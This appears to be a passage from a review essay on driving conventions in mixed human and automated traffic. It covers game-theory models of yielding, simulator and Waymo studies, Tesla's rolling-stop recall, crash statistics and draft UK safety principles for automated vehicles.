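Dividing money is closer to a convention. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models 100 people who propose a split and 100 who accept or reject it. Offering half and insisting on half is an equilibrium, but so is offering a tenth and accepting a tenth. When payoffs hardly affected whom people copied, a single AI agent that rejected low offers was enough to establish equal splits. When payoffs almost entirely determined whom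 people copied, it took about 58 such agents. AI agents that always offered half did not help in that case, because their generosity gave nobody a reason to reject low offers.

Other problems combine a social dilemma with a convention. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) modelled software that schedules household appliances when electricity costs more at busy times. All households would gain if they took turns, but they often end up paying the higher price. Adding agents that act on a signal everyone can observe made turn-taking more likely.

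The people in all four models are simulated. Chen and colleagues tested something closer to a committed minority with real people, in a group of 24 that included eight AI agents. When they instructed the agents to keep their own wording, final agreement was 9.6% lower than with ordinary agents. The agents gained influence over the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence over the words. But they did not bring the group over to their convention, even though they made up a third of the group.

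This does not contradict the 25% result, because the group had no established convention to overturn, and members wrote whole sentences instead of choosing a name, so they could move part of the way towards each other. The instruction also made the agents more persistent, but their behaviour could still change. Like the experiment's other results, this one comes from very few groups.

The experiment also suggests that bots may have less influence when people recognise them as bots. Chen and colleagues report that people at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, and adopted it only as it became common in the group. Centola's confederates faced no such resistance because nobody could identify them. If people can recognise an automated vehicle, they may learn to expect different behaviour from it than from human drivers. They would then learn little from it about what other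 people will do, and even a large fleet might not overturn the human convention.

### Names are easier to change than habits

The critical masses from naming experiments may be far too low for driving. Drivers who switch sides of the road have to overcome years of practice and risk a crash, while participants who switch names have nothing to unlearn and risk 10 cents.

Higher stakes alone do not raise the critical mass in these models. If a match and a mismatch both matter a thousand times more, the best reply to any mixture of conventions stays the same. The critical mass does rise if the old convention has an advantage over the new one. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that people become attached to established behaviour, but expect this attachment to require only a slightly larger minority.

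That is true only if the attachment is weak. If matching on the old name is worth 10% more than matching on the new one, the calculation above gives a critical mass of about 29% instead of 24%. If it is worth twice as much, the critical mass is about 43%.

A habit differs from a lasting preference because a driver does most of the relearning only once. But this gives the driver a reason to wait until the change looks permanent. In the calculation, the new name spreads because 3.4% of the ordinary members switch after a chance run of meetings with it. Drivers would be unlikely to retrain themselves on so little evidence, and if nobody responds to chance runs, the spread may never begin. In this respect, a habit that is hard to change has the same effect as a long memory.

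The groups that stayed on blue partly support the objection, since a high penalty for mismatches discouraged members from switching first and kept the groups on a colour nobody preferred any longer. But that penalty is different from the effort of learning a new habit.

If habits raise the critical mass, larger minorities can also fail to overturn the convention. A minority that fails still does harm, because its members never adopt the majority's convention. With 20% committed in the calculation above, about a third of all meetings are mismatches, and these continue for as long as the minority remains.

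## Simulations and driving experiments on right of way in mixed traffic

Drivers all get what they want by keeping to the same side of the road. But when two cars reach a junction together, only one can go first, and each driver would usually prefer to be that one. The convention here determines who yields, and people who notice that a vehicle yields too readily may take advantage of it.

### The Hawk–Dove game

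Game theorists model this conflict with the Hawk–Dove game, also called Chicken after the dare in which two people drive straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism* (Shirado, 2025) used the game to study coordination because drivers face a similar choice at junctions and when changing lanes.

*How Can Autonomous Road Vehicles Coexist with Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2022) gives the payoffs below for two human drivers. Pushing means accelerating to take priority. Each payoff is a reward for going first minus costs such as effort, fuel and risk. If both drivers are willing to yield, the one with the right of way goes first, and each driver has the right of way half the time.

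| | B yields | B pushes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0.1, 0.1 | −0.4, 0.35 |
| A pushes | 0.35, −0.4 | −0.65, −0.65 |

If B yields, A does better by pushing (0.35 instead of 0.1). If B pushes, A does better by yielding (−0.4 instead of −0.65). It is therefore an equilibrium for A to push and B to yield, and another for A to yield and B to push. The narrow road also has two equilibria, but here A prefers the first and B prefers the second.

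A rule such as "whoever arrives first goes first" gives two drivers different roles, as a traffic light does, so one goes and the other yields. If the drivers follow different rules, both may go and risk a crash, or both may yield and wait for each other.

Being predictable also has a different effect when interests conflict. If everyone knows a vehicle will yield, others have a reason to push ahead of it, whereas knowing that it will keep left gives them a reason to keep left too, which suits both sides.

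### Entering a population of human drivers

Bitar and colleagues asked whether automated vehicles could establish themselves among people who exploit them in this way. They assumed that when a person and an automated vehicle both push, the person goes first 80% of the time rather than 50%, because the automated vehicle is more risk-averse. They based this assumption on predictions by other researchers and on experiments in which people expected machines to cooperate but rarely cooperated in return.

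When both push, the assumption raises the person's payoff from −0.65 to −0.35, slightly better than the −0.4 from yielding. Pushing is then the person's better choice whatever the automated vehicle does, and the vehicle's best reply is always to yield. The average payoffs to the vehicle named on the left are as follows.

| | Meets an automated vehicle | Meets a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
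| Automated vehicle | 0.05 | −0.20 |
| Human-driven vehicle | 0.35 | −0.15 |

In this model, the type of vehicle with the higher average payoff spreads, because people buy more of it or imitate how it drives. The first automated vehicles encounter almost only human drivers, so their average payoff is −0.20, compared with −0.15 for human drivers, and they disappear. Biologists call a population that can keep out newcomers in this way evolutionarily stable.

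Bitar and colleagues then let automated vehicles communicate, so that two of them always cooperate and earn 0.3 each. By these payoffs, automated vehicles still earn 0.05 less on average than human drivers, whatever their share of traffic. At a share p, they earn 0.5p − 0.20 and human drivers earn 0.5p − 0.15. A subsidy closed the gap. The subsidy was largest when automated vehicles were rare and ended when they reached half of the traffic, where their share also settled.

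The result depends heavily on the 80% figure. If people won fewer than 75% of these contests, their best reply to a vehicle that pushes would be to yield. That would add an equilibrium in which the automated vehicle goes first, so the payoffs alone would not determine who exploits whom.

### Clusters of automated vehicles

In that model, any vehicle could meet any other. Bitar, Watling and Romano (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Spatial Parameters in Modelling the Evolutionary Interaction*, instead placed the vehicles on a 50 by 50 grid of regions, each dominated by either automated or human-driven vehicles.

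1. One vehicle from each region drove a random route through nearby regions and had six meetings, each with the type of vehicle that dominated the region it was in.
2. Each vehicle added its payoffs from these meetings to its total from earlier rounds.
3. Each region compared its total with those of its eight neighbours and adopted the vehicle type of whichever region had the highest.

Human-driven vehicles that never changed type surrounded the grid. The researchers ran 162 simulations of 300 rounds each, starting with automated vehicles in 1%, 5% or 10% of the regions.

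Every vehicle pushed or yielded with equal probability, so only the average payoff of each kind of meeting mattered. These averages can be calculated from the payoffs that Bitar and colleagues list.

| | Meets an automated vehicle | Meets a human-driven vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle, scenario A | 0.300 | 0.025 |
| Automated vehicle, scenario B | 0.325 | 0.025 |
| Human-driven vehicle | 0.325 | 0.150 |

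In both scenarios, human-driven vehicles do at least as well as automated ones, whichever type they meet. If any vehicle could meet any other, human-driven vehicles should therefore keep automated ones out. On the grid, however, automated vehicles often survived.

| Starting condition | Survived in scenario A | Survived in scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | 3 of 9 runs | 6 of 9 runs |
| Three clusters | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
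| Six clusters | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Trips reaching 2 regions away | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Trips reaching 4 regions away | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Trips reaching 6 regions away | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

This happens for the same reason that a split state can last when each group mostly meets its own kind. An automated vehicle deep inside a cluster earns about 0.3 per meeting, while a human driver far from any cluster earns 0.15. In scenario A, an automated vehicle earns more than that distant human driver if more than 45% of its meetings are with other automated vehicles. Small clusters and long trips reduce this share.

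Small clusters nearly always died out. Under the standard conditions of scenario B, a single cluster needed about 40 regions to survive, but a starting share of 1% is only 25. Clusters that survived did not take over. In scenario A, automated vehicles that started with 10% of the regions typically ended with between 4% and 9%.

Bitar and colleagues suggest introducing automated vehicles as local fleets, such as shuttles on a loop in a town centre. But the advantage of clustering follows from their assumption that automated vehicles get the highest payoffs when they meet each other and the lowest when they meet people. If people generally let automated vehicles go first, spreading them out might work better. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check the payoffs against real data. They intended the simulations to compare starting conditions, not to forecast how many automated vehicles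 there will be.

The 2023 payoffs also differ from Hawk–Dove. When two human drivers meet, each earns 0.2 more by pushing than by yielding, whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. This does not affect the simulation, because its vehicles never choose between pushing and yielding. For the same reason, the simulation cannot show a convention about yielding emerging or changing, only which type of vehicle spreads.

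### Payoffs estimated from real lane changes

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, estimated payoffs from recorded traffic instead of assuming them. They used data from Waymo, an American company that operates automated taxis, and found 7,636 lane changes in which one vehicle moved in front of another. In 5,397 of these, both drivers were human. In 1,706, a human driver moved in front of a Waymo vehicle, and in 533, a Waymo vehicle moved in front of a human driver.

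An algorithm sorted the vehicles into two groups by how they moved, and the researchers labelled one group cooperative and the other defective, meaning roughly "aggressive". Cooperative vehicles changed lanes slowly and smoothly, or braked when another vehicle moved in front of them. Among vehicles changing lanes, 69% of Waymo vehicles and 58% of human drivers were cooperative. Among the vehicles behind them, 33% of Waymo vehicles and 26% of human drivers were cooperative.

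Chung and colleagues then estimated each vehicle's payoff from each combination of behaviours, given the speeds and gaps just before the lane change. They assumed that vehicles choose between the two behaviours by the same formula as Young's agents, which err less often when an error would reduce their payoff more. They selected the payoffs that best explain the observed behaviour.

The researchers called an event a social dilemma for a vehicle if the vehicle would gain from mutual cooperation but had a reason to be aggressive. That reason determined which game the vehicle was in.

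| Game | Aggression pays against a cooperative vehicle | Aggression pays against an aggressive vehicle | Events, vehicle changing lanes | Events, vehicle behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | yes | yes | 85 | 381 |
| Stag hunt | no | yes | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | yes | no | 4 | 54 |
| No social dilemma | – | – | 7,367 | 6,788 |

Lane changes were a social dilemma for the vehicle changing lanes in about 4% of events and for the vehicle behind in about 11%. Only 33 events were dilemmas for both vehicles, all between two human drivers. The game of Chicken was rare, which suggests that modeling every meeting as a contest over priority exaggerates the conflict in ordinary traffic.

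The data may also understate conflict. They include only completed lane changes, so they leave out drivers who tried to merge and gave up because nobody made room. A vehicle that brakes hard because someone cuts in also counts as cooperative. Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies and present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method.

They next simulated 400 vehicles on a grid, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were automated. At each step, every vehicle played a randomly chosen recorded lane change with its neighbours. It then sometimes copied a neighbour of its own type, most often one that had done better. Initially, 51% of automated vehicles and 42% of human drivers were cooperative. Overall cooperation rose at all three shares and was highest at 50%.

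The automated vehicles did not always contribute to the rise in cooperation. When they made up 20% of traffic and their positions were fixed, about as many cooperated at the end as at the start, probably because they had few other automated vehicles to copy. Their cooperation grew faster when the researchers occasionally shuffled the vehicles' positions. In reality, a developer can update a whole fleet at once, so having few others to copy may not be an obstacle. Waymo's data contained no lane changes between two automated vehicles, so the researchers assumed that such an encounter has the same value to an automated vehicle as one with a person.

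### Adaptation at a T-junction

At a T-junction, a driver on the minor road has to wait for a gap in the major-road traffic. The convention sets who has priority but not how small a gap a driver may take. Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, studied whether people accept different gaps when some of the traffic is automated. They analysed data from 95 of the 114 participants in a driving-simulator experiment.

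Participants first drove on larger roads, where they could see how the other vehicles behaved. In the mixed scenarios, half of those vehicles were automated. One group met cautious automated vehicles, which kept 3.5 seconds behind the vehicle in front, while another met less cautious ones, which kept 1.5 seconds behind. In some drives the automated vehicles were yellow, and participants knew that the colour marked them as automated. At the junctions, the gaps ranged from 3 to 10 seconds for all types of vehicle, so any change in participants' behaviour had to come from the vehicles' appearance or from what participants had seen earlier.

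The clearest change in behavior was around automated vehicles that were marked and less cautious. The fitted model gives an anxious driver on a first drive a 7% chance of taking a 5-second gap in front of such a vehicle, compared with 13% in front of a human-driven one. This difference was not quite statistically significant, and the model predicts the opposite for gaps longer than about seven seconds. In traffic with cautious automated vehicles, only gap size mattered in the best-fitting model.

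Reddy and colleagues put these results into a traffic simulation of one junction, with 600 vehicles an hour on the major road and 200 human-driven vehicles an hour on the minor road. The table gives the median delay on the minor road, calculated from the differences they report.

| Automated share of major-road traffic | Less cautious, unmarked | Less cautious, marked | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
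| 0% | 39 s | 39 s | 39 s |
| 25% | 53 s | 93 s | 58 s |
| 50% | 62 s | 102 s | 103 s |
| 75% | 92 s | 167 s | 209 s |

Much of the delay comes from how automated vehicles space themselves and has little to do with how people treat them. Human drivers tend to bunch together, which leaves large gaps between groups. Automated vehicles that keep their distance spread the traffic out, and the resulting gaps are often too small for anyone to enter. Delays on the major road changed by only a second or two, so nearly all of the added delay fell on people waiting to join it.

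### Low shares of cautious vehicles

Cautious vehicles can also slow traffic on roads without junctions. *Traffic Flow Analysis in Mixed Environments With Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Ahnan and Yun, 2026) simulated a toll road in Jakarta with different shares of cautious automated vehicles.

| Automated share | Average speed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47 km/h | 54 s |
| 10% | 28 km/h | 91 s |
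| 40% | 32 km/h | 55 s |
| 90% | 40 km/h | 16 s |
| 100% | 63 km/h | 20 s |

It is plausible that low shares of automated vehicles reduce traffic flow. According to Reddy and colleagues, a 2017 simulation by Calvert and colleagues also found a slight reduction, because the automated vehicles left longer gaps, and found that traffic improved only when their share exceeded 70%.

The size of the effect is much less credible. Ahnan and Yun list a following time of 5 seconds for human drivers, whereas Reddy and colleagues used 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, based on earlier measurements. Several of Ahnan and Yun's other settings are also at the extreme end of the ranges in earlier studies. Their simulation is therefore weak evidence that replacing one car in ten would cut speeds by 40%.

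### Whether people exploit cautious vehicles

Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how people respond to different ways of yielding. Fifty drivers from New York City wore virtual-reality headsets and each drove through 12 encounters with an automated vehicle at a junction. The vehicle matched the driver's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It either always yielded, never yielded, or responded to the driver using a model trained on encounters between people.

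*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports who crossed first. The last two columns add up the trials in which one side had legal priority because it came from the right.

| Automated vehicle | Person crossed first, all trials | When the vehicle had priority | When the person had priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 (76%) | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 |
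| Responds to the driver | 116 of 200 (58%) | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 (5%) | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 |

People usually did what the Hawk–Dove game predicts, going ahead of a vehicle that yielded and waiting for one that pushed ahead. They went before the always-yielding vehicle almost as often when it had priority as when they did. They may simply have gone when the vehicle yielded, rather than setting out to exploit it, because all the vehicles looked alike and came in random order, so drivers could not know beforehand which one would yield.

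Many of the drivers may not have known that the vehicle had priority. When Yang and colleagues asked what decides who yields, 46 of the 50 mentioned the order of arrival, and only four mentioned the rule about yielding to the right.

The always-yielding vehicle also caused the most hesitation. It approached at a slow, constant speed, and some drivers could not tell whether it would stop. One driver said it reminded them of meeting Waymo vehicles in San Francisco, where both cars sometimes stood still for up to 30 seconds. Those delays happened because both sides yielded, not because an aggressive driver took advantage of the cautious vehicle.

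The vehicle that never yielded caused no more hesitation than the responsive one, but drivers found it the most stressful of the three, and 20 of them called it aggressive. They found the responsive vehicle the least stressful and the most familiar. A vehicle can therefore keep other drivers from taking advantage of it without always making them yield.

Other studies provide more direct evidence of exploitation. *Game-theoretic Strategies in Mixed Traffic* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, found that people were more likely to exploit automated vehicles with a conservative driving style. Aggressive automated vehicles made people more passive, but their manoeuvres also became riskier. Reddy and colleagues describe a study by Ma and Zhang in which people watched videos of traffic and stated what they would do. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to take advantage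 of automated vehicles, while defensive drivers treated automated and human-driven vehicles alike. *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles* (Zhang, Ling and Awad, 2023), an online survey, also found that how differently people treated the two depended on their own driving style.

Surveys and videos measure what people say they would do, and participants answer without any risk of a crash. Even so, these results are evidence against the assumption that all human drivers force automated vehicles to yield. If only some do, a cautious vehicle loses less than Bitar and colleagues assume.

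### Marking a vehicle as automated

People can treat automated vehicles differently as a group only if they can recognise them. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers following an automated vehicle changed their behaviour only when they could see that it was automated.

How people respond to knowing that a vehicle is automated seems to depend on what they believe about such vehicles. Reddy and colleagues review a simulator study by Trende and colleagues in which people pulled out in front of marked automated vehicles more often than in front of human-driven ones, although both drove similarly. The researchers had told participants that automated vehicles drive to avoid collisions. In a field test by Soni and colleagues with 18 drivers, participants also accepted smaller gaps in front of a vehicle they believed was automated, and even smaller gaps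 after hearing positive information about such vehicles.

The participants in the T-junction experiment received no such information and had to judge from experience. In an earlier analysis of that experiment, Reddy and colleagues found that drivers accepted the smallest gaps in front of cautious vehicles that were marked, and waited for the largest gaps in front of less cautious vehicles that were marked. Marking thus helped people exploit the cautious vehicles and made them more careful with the less cautious ones. The evidence for exploitation is weaker, because the 2025 model for cautious vehicles needed no term for marking.

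Marking a vehicle as automated also affects how people follow it. In *Driving simulator study for the effects of autonomous vehicles on drivers behaviour*, Calvi, D'Amico and colleagues had 40 people follow a marked automated vehicle, an unmarked one and a conventional car. At constant speed, people drove least safely behind the conventional car. When the vehicle in front braked, they drove most safely behind the conventional car, although they reacted fastest behind the marked automated vehicle.

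### Copied following distances

People may also copy how automated vehicles drive. Connected automated vehicles can travel in platoons, lines of vehicles with very short gaps between them. Reddy et al. review simulator studies, including those by Gouy et al. and Schoenmakers et al., in which people who drove alongside platoons left less distance to the vehicle ahead. This could be dangerous because people react more slowly than connected vehicles.

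A driver who follows an automated vehicle closely may simply trust it to move smoothly. Evidence from real roads conflicts on whether people do follow these vehicles more closely. Reddy and colleagues cite two analyses of the same Waymo data, one of which found that people left shorter time gaps behind automated vehicles than behind human-driven ones, while the other found longer gaps. The two teams presumably selected or processed the data differently, so neither result safely supports a general claim about human drivers.

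In a simulator study by Stange and colleagues, participants also drove more slowly as the share of automated vehicles rose. The automated vehicles kept closer to the speed limit than the simulated human drivers did, so participants may have copied them or been stuck behind them. Participants also more often came within one second of the automated vehicle in front, which suggests that at least some were stuck.

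### When the human driver is an assumption

Most traffic simulations of automated vehicles use a model of human driving that researchers fitted to traffic without automated vehicles. Reddy and colleagues tested how much this matters by running their T-junction simulation with and without the changes they had measured in people's behaviour. For marked, less cautious automated vehicles, including the changes raised the median delay on the minor road by 49% to 76%. For the other automated vehicles, it changed the delay by at most 10%. No one could have known in advance which case would be sensitive to the human model.

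Even a model that includes adaptation holds it fixed at the level measured in the experiment. Participants in the T-junction experiment drove for about an hour, and half of the traffic they met in mixed scenarios was automated. They never waited long at a junction, but the simulated drivers often waited more than a minute, and a real driver who had waited that long might accept a much smaller gap. Reddy and colleagues expect that people who grow used to cautious automated vehicles may push in front of them more often, but a simulated driver with a fixed rule for accepting gaps cannot change its behaviour in this way.

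Broaddus and colleagues criticise another common assumption, that people choose the best available action. They instead fitted a formula to how drivers behaved in the virtual-reality experiment. It predicts how hard a person accelerates or brakes from the positions of both vehicles over the preceding three seconds, with a half-second delay for the person to react. But the formula describes only how 50 New Yorkers responded to three programmed vehicles in one session.

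The assumption matters most when it concerns the behaviour being studied. A simulation in which people always make automated vehicles give way can show what would happen to those vehicles, but it isn't evidence that people would act that way. To find out, researchers would have to observe the same drivers over months as they learn how recognisable automated vehicles behave.

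## Which human convention an automated vehicle should follow when law and custom differ

Developers can train an automated vehicle on recorded traffic so that it drives as local people do. This works only if local people follow one convention, developers can tell what it is, and it is worth copying. All three conditions are doubtful where drivers commonly break a traffic law.

### Rolling stops

At an all-way stop, a kind of intersection common in North America, every driver must stop completely, but many people just slow down and roll through. In October 2020 Tesla released software that did the same, as part of Full Self-Driving (Beta), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while a person supervises.

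Tesla later described the function in a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have switched the function on, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Visibility had to be good enough, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection. Every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

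Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then decided to recall the 53,822 cars that had the software. An update sent over the internet disabled the rolling-stop function, so owners did not have to bring their cars in. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function, although supervising drivers may have prevented some. But rolling stops are illegal in most states, as Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system* pointed out.

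The habit was common and easy to identify, but the form Tesla copied was hardly a convention, because these cars rolled only when they detected nobody nearby to coordinate with. Removing the function therefore disrupted little coordination, except perhaps with a driver close behind who did not expect a full stop.

People also disagree about whether automated vehicles should make rolling stops. For *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) interviewed a San Francisco resident who makes rolling stops when she thinks it is safe. She dislikes being behind a Waymo taxi that stops fully on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust Waymo's vehicles to judge the risk.

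Lawmakers can also change the rule to fit the habit. According to Green Car Reports' *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs*, several US states now let cyclists make rolling stops, though the article identified no state that allows them for cars. Even after Tesla disabled its rolling-stop function, regulators pressed the company in February 2023 into recalling all 362,758 vehicles with the software, partly because of incomplete stops (Fortune, 2023).

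### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo had the opposite problem. According to Bindley, its taxis used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, and they readily let other drivers in. Chris Ludwick, a director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that vehicles become disruptive when they are too passive. The company therefore made them "confidently assertive", which Ludwick called necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy traffic. Waymo also wants its vehicles to blend in and be more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*.

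In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line. One law forbids crossing the line and another forbids obstructing traffic, so a vehicle that waits behind the truck obeys the first but breaks the second. Custom settles the conflict. People drive around the truck, and Waymo's vehicles now do the same.

Other changes are harder to defend in this way. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that Waymo vehicles had begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crossing. Many drivers do this, although it is technically against the rules, but it can alarm pedestrians. One told Bindley he was "taken off guard" when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed the front of it.

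In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make a U-turn where a sign prohibited it. Bindley also heard second-hand of a Waymo making a rolling stop, although the company says its vehicles are designed to stop fully. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so it is unclear which resulted from the new driving style and which were mistakes.

Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* (2025) defines good driving as meeting society's expectations, including customs and courtesy as well as safety. But people's expectations differ. One frequent passenger was pleased that the taxis had become agile enough to use downtown, while a pedestrian preferred them when they followed traffic law strictly.

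A vehicle can avoid crashes and still drive in ways that others don't expect. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, behind a car that set off, cruised and braked to a halt. The system passed with no collisions in 120 runs, but it always cruised more than three seconds behind the other car and stopped about 7.5 metres short of it, however hard that car had braked. The researchers classed both gaps as "ultra-conservative". In city traffic, other drivers might well cut into gaps that long.

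### Crashes from behind

If cautious or strictly lawful vehicles surprise the drivers behind them, those drivers should run into them more often. US crash reports seem to confirm this. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) classified 1,437 crashes of light automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025 for NHTSA. Of these, 31% were rear-end crashes, and in 97% of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

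That percentage would be high even if automated vehicles surprised nobody, as long as they rarely ran into anyone themselves. Telling the two explanations apart requires the per-mile rate of each kind of crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) calculates these rates for Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough mileage data. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities up to the end of 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

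| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Ran into a vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | −91% |
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | −40% |
| Struck at an angle or from the side at a crossing | 0.46 | 1.18 | −61% |

Other drivers therefore did not run into Waymo vehicles more often than into human-driven ones, and probably did so less often. The estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher.

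The improvement was still smaller than for other types of crash. One explanation is that the driver behind largely controls whether a rear-end crash happens, so better driving by the vehicle in front can prevent only some of these crashes. Another is that Waymo's vehicles surprise some drivers, which cancels part of the benefit of their safer driving. The crash rates fit both explanations.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Its vehicles were in 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, compared with an estimated 169 for human drivers over the same distance. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an estimated 404. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The figures do not separate crashes in which the Waymo vehicle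 struck another vehicle from those in which it was struck.

Critics often quote such shares. According to The Verge Today, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told a US Senate committee that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with 30% of human drivers' crashes. The 80% figure is far above the 31% that Wiacek found across all operators, perhaps because the group counted any damage to the rear of the vehicle. Even if the figure is right, it is a share of crashes, so it does not show that Waymo's vehicles are struck unusually often.

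Wiacek also recorded that, of the driverless vehicles struck from behind, 78% had stopped before the crash, 13% were moving slowly at a steady speed, and 9% were slowing down. Sudden braking therefore seems unlikely to have caused most of these crashes. But "stopped" includes both a vehicle that had waited a minute at a red light and one that had just made a full stop where the driver behind expected it to roll through.

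Individual crash reports sometimes contain more detail. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from Mountain View, California, in which a pickup truck stopped behind a Waymo at a red light, then drove forward into it. The Waymo did nothing unusual, and the pickup's driver may have been distracted. However, operators write these reports themselves and cannot know what the other driver expected.

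Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked for signs of abrupt braking in more serious crashes involving driverless vehicles from several operators. Among vehicles struck from behind, 52% of automated vehicles were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang saw no sign in the data that driving style makes automated vehicles more likely to be struck. The figures only weakly support that conclusion, because a vehicle hit while braking hard would still be moving.

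The data also leave out some of the harm a surprising vehicle could cause. Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so it would miss a crash in which a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit someone else. A better test would compare how often other drivers hit Waymo's vehicles on the same streets before and after the company made its vehicles more assertive.

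### Broken rules and missed customs

As Waymo has expanded to 15 US cities, its vehicles have kept encountering situations they have "no script to handle", according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). The vehicles sometimes fail by breaking a clear rule and sometimes by missing a custom that the rules don't cover.

Law and custom agree that drivers should stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. Drivers expect each other to stop, and children rely on it. MotorBiscuit reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Waymo taxis that allegedly drove around such buses. Schools in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 violations. Waymo said it could fix the problem with a software update, which would only need to make the vehicles obey the law.

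Emergencies are less clear-cut. A 2024 article in The Verge Today listed blocking ambulances and running red lights among the failures of automated taxis. A taxi that stands still in front of an ambulance fails in its duty to make way. If it moves to the opposite side from everyone else, it breaks with local custom and may still block the gap, as the two language models trained on different countries' rules did in simulation. Teaching a vehicle to recognise sirens would fix only the failure to move.

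Dead traffic lights also involve both law and custom. In California and many other states, drivers must treat an intersection with dead lights as an all-way stop. But where there are several lanes in each direction, drivers can easily lose track of who arrived first, and they then settle the order by gesturing and edging forward. An automated vehicle that waits until its turn is certain could obey the law and still hold up traffic.

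### What regulators require

Britain has gone furthest in writing down how automated vehicles should behave. Its Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Under the Act, the government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely and legally". A Statement of Safety Principles will guide that judgement. It must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the standard British courts already apply to people.

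The draft, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets a standard above that of the average driver, who may be skilled but is sometimes careless, distracted or drunk. It describes careful and competent driving through ten principles rather than a target number of crashes. Three of them bear directly on conventions:

- Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guide to using British roads.
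- They should behave predictably, in ways that other road users understand.
- Their design should take account of the place where they will operate. Any human driving data used to judge their safety should come from comparable places, and from British drivers who are sober, attentive and "follow traffic rules".

The last principle allows for local custom only if it is lawful. On a road where most people drive slightly above the speed limit, developers would have to compare their vehicle with the few who don't, and a vehicle that drove like them would be slower than most of the traffic. The draft does not rank obeying the law above being predictable, or explain what to do when the two conflict.

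These principles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full regulatory framework by late 2027.

A United Nations regulation on automated driving uses nearly the same benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". The regulation was still awaiting adoption when the Department for Transport published the draft in June 2026, and the department expected it to take effect in early 2027. The phrase leaves much to interpretation. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, takes it to mean someone who drives well enough to start training as a driving examiner. Such a driver would probably go around the delivery truck.

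US federal regulators have mostly acted after problems appeared, through recalls and investigations such as those over rolling stops and school buses. Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and the figures above come from those reports. It raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025. In 2026 it sought approval, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, to continue the scheme for three more years.

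States write most of the traffic laws that these vehicles must follow. When police stopped the Waymo in San Bruno, they could not ticket it because California law required a human driver to receive the ticket. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* reported that a law taking effect in July 2026 would make companies liable for their vehicles' traffic violations. That liability would give operators in California a stronger reason not to copy human drivers' illegal habits.

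### Moving to another country

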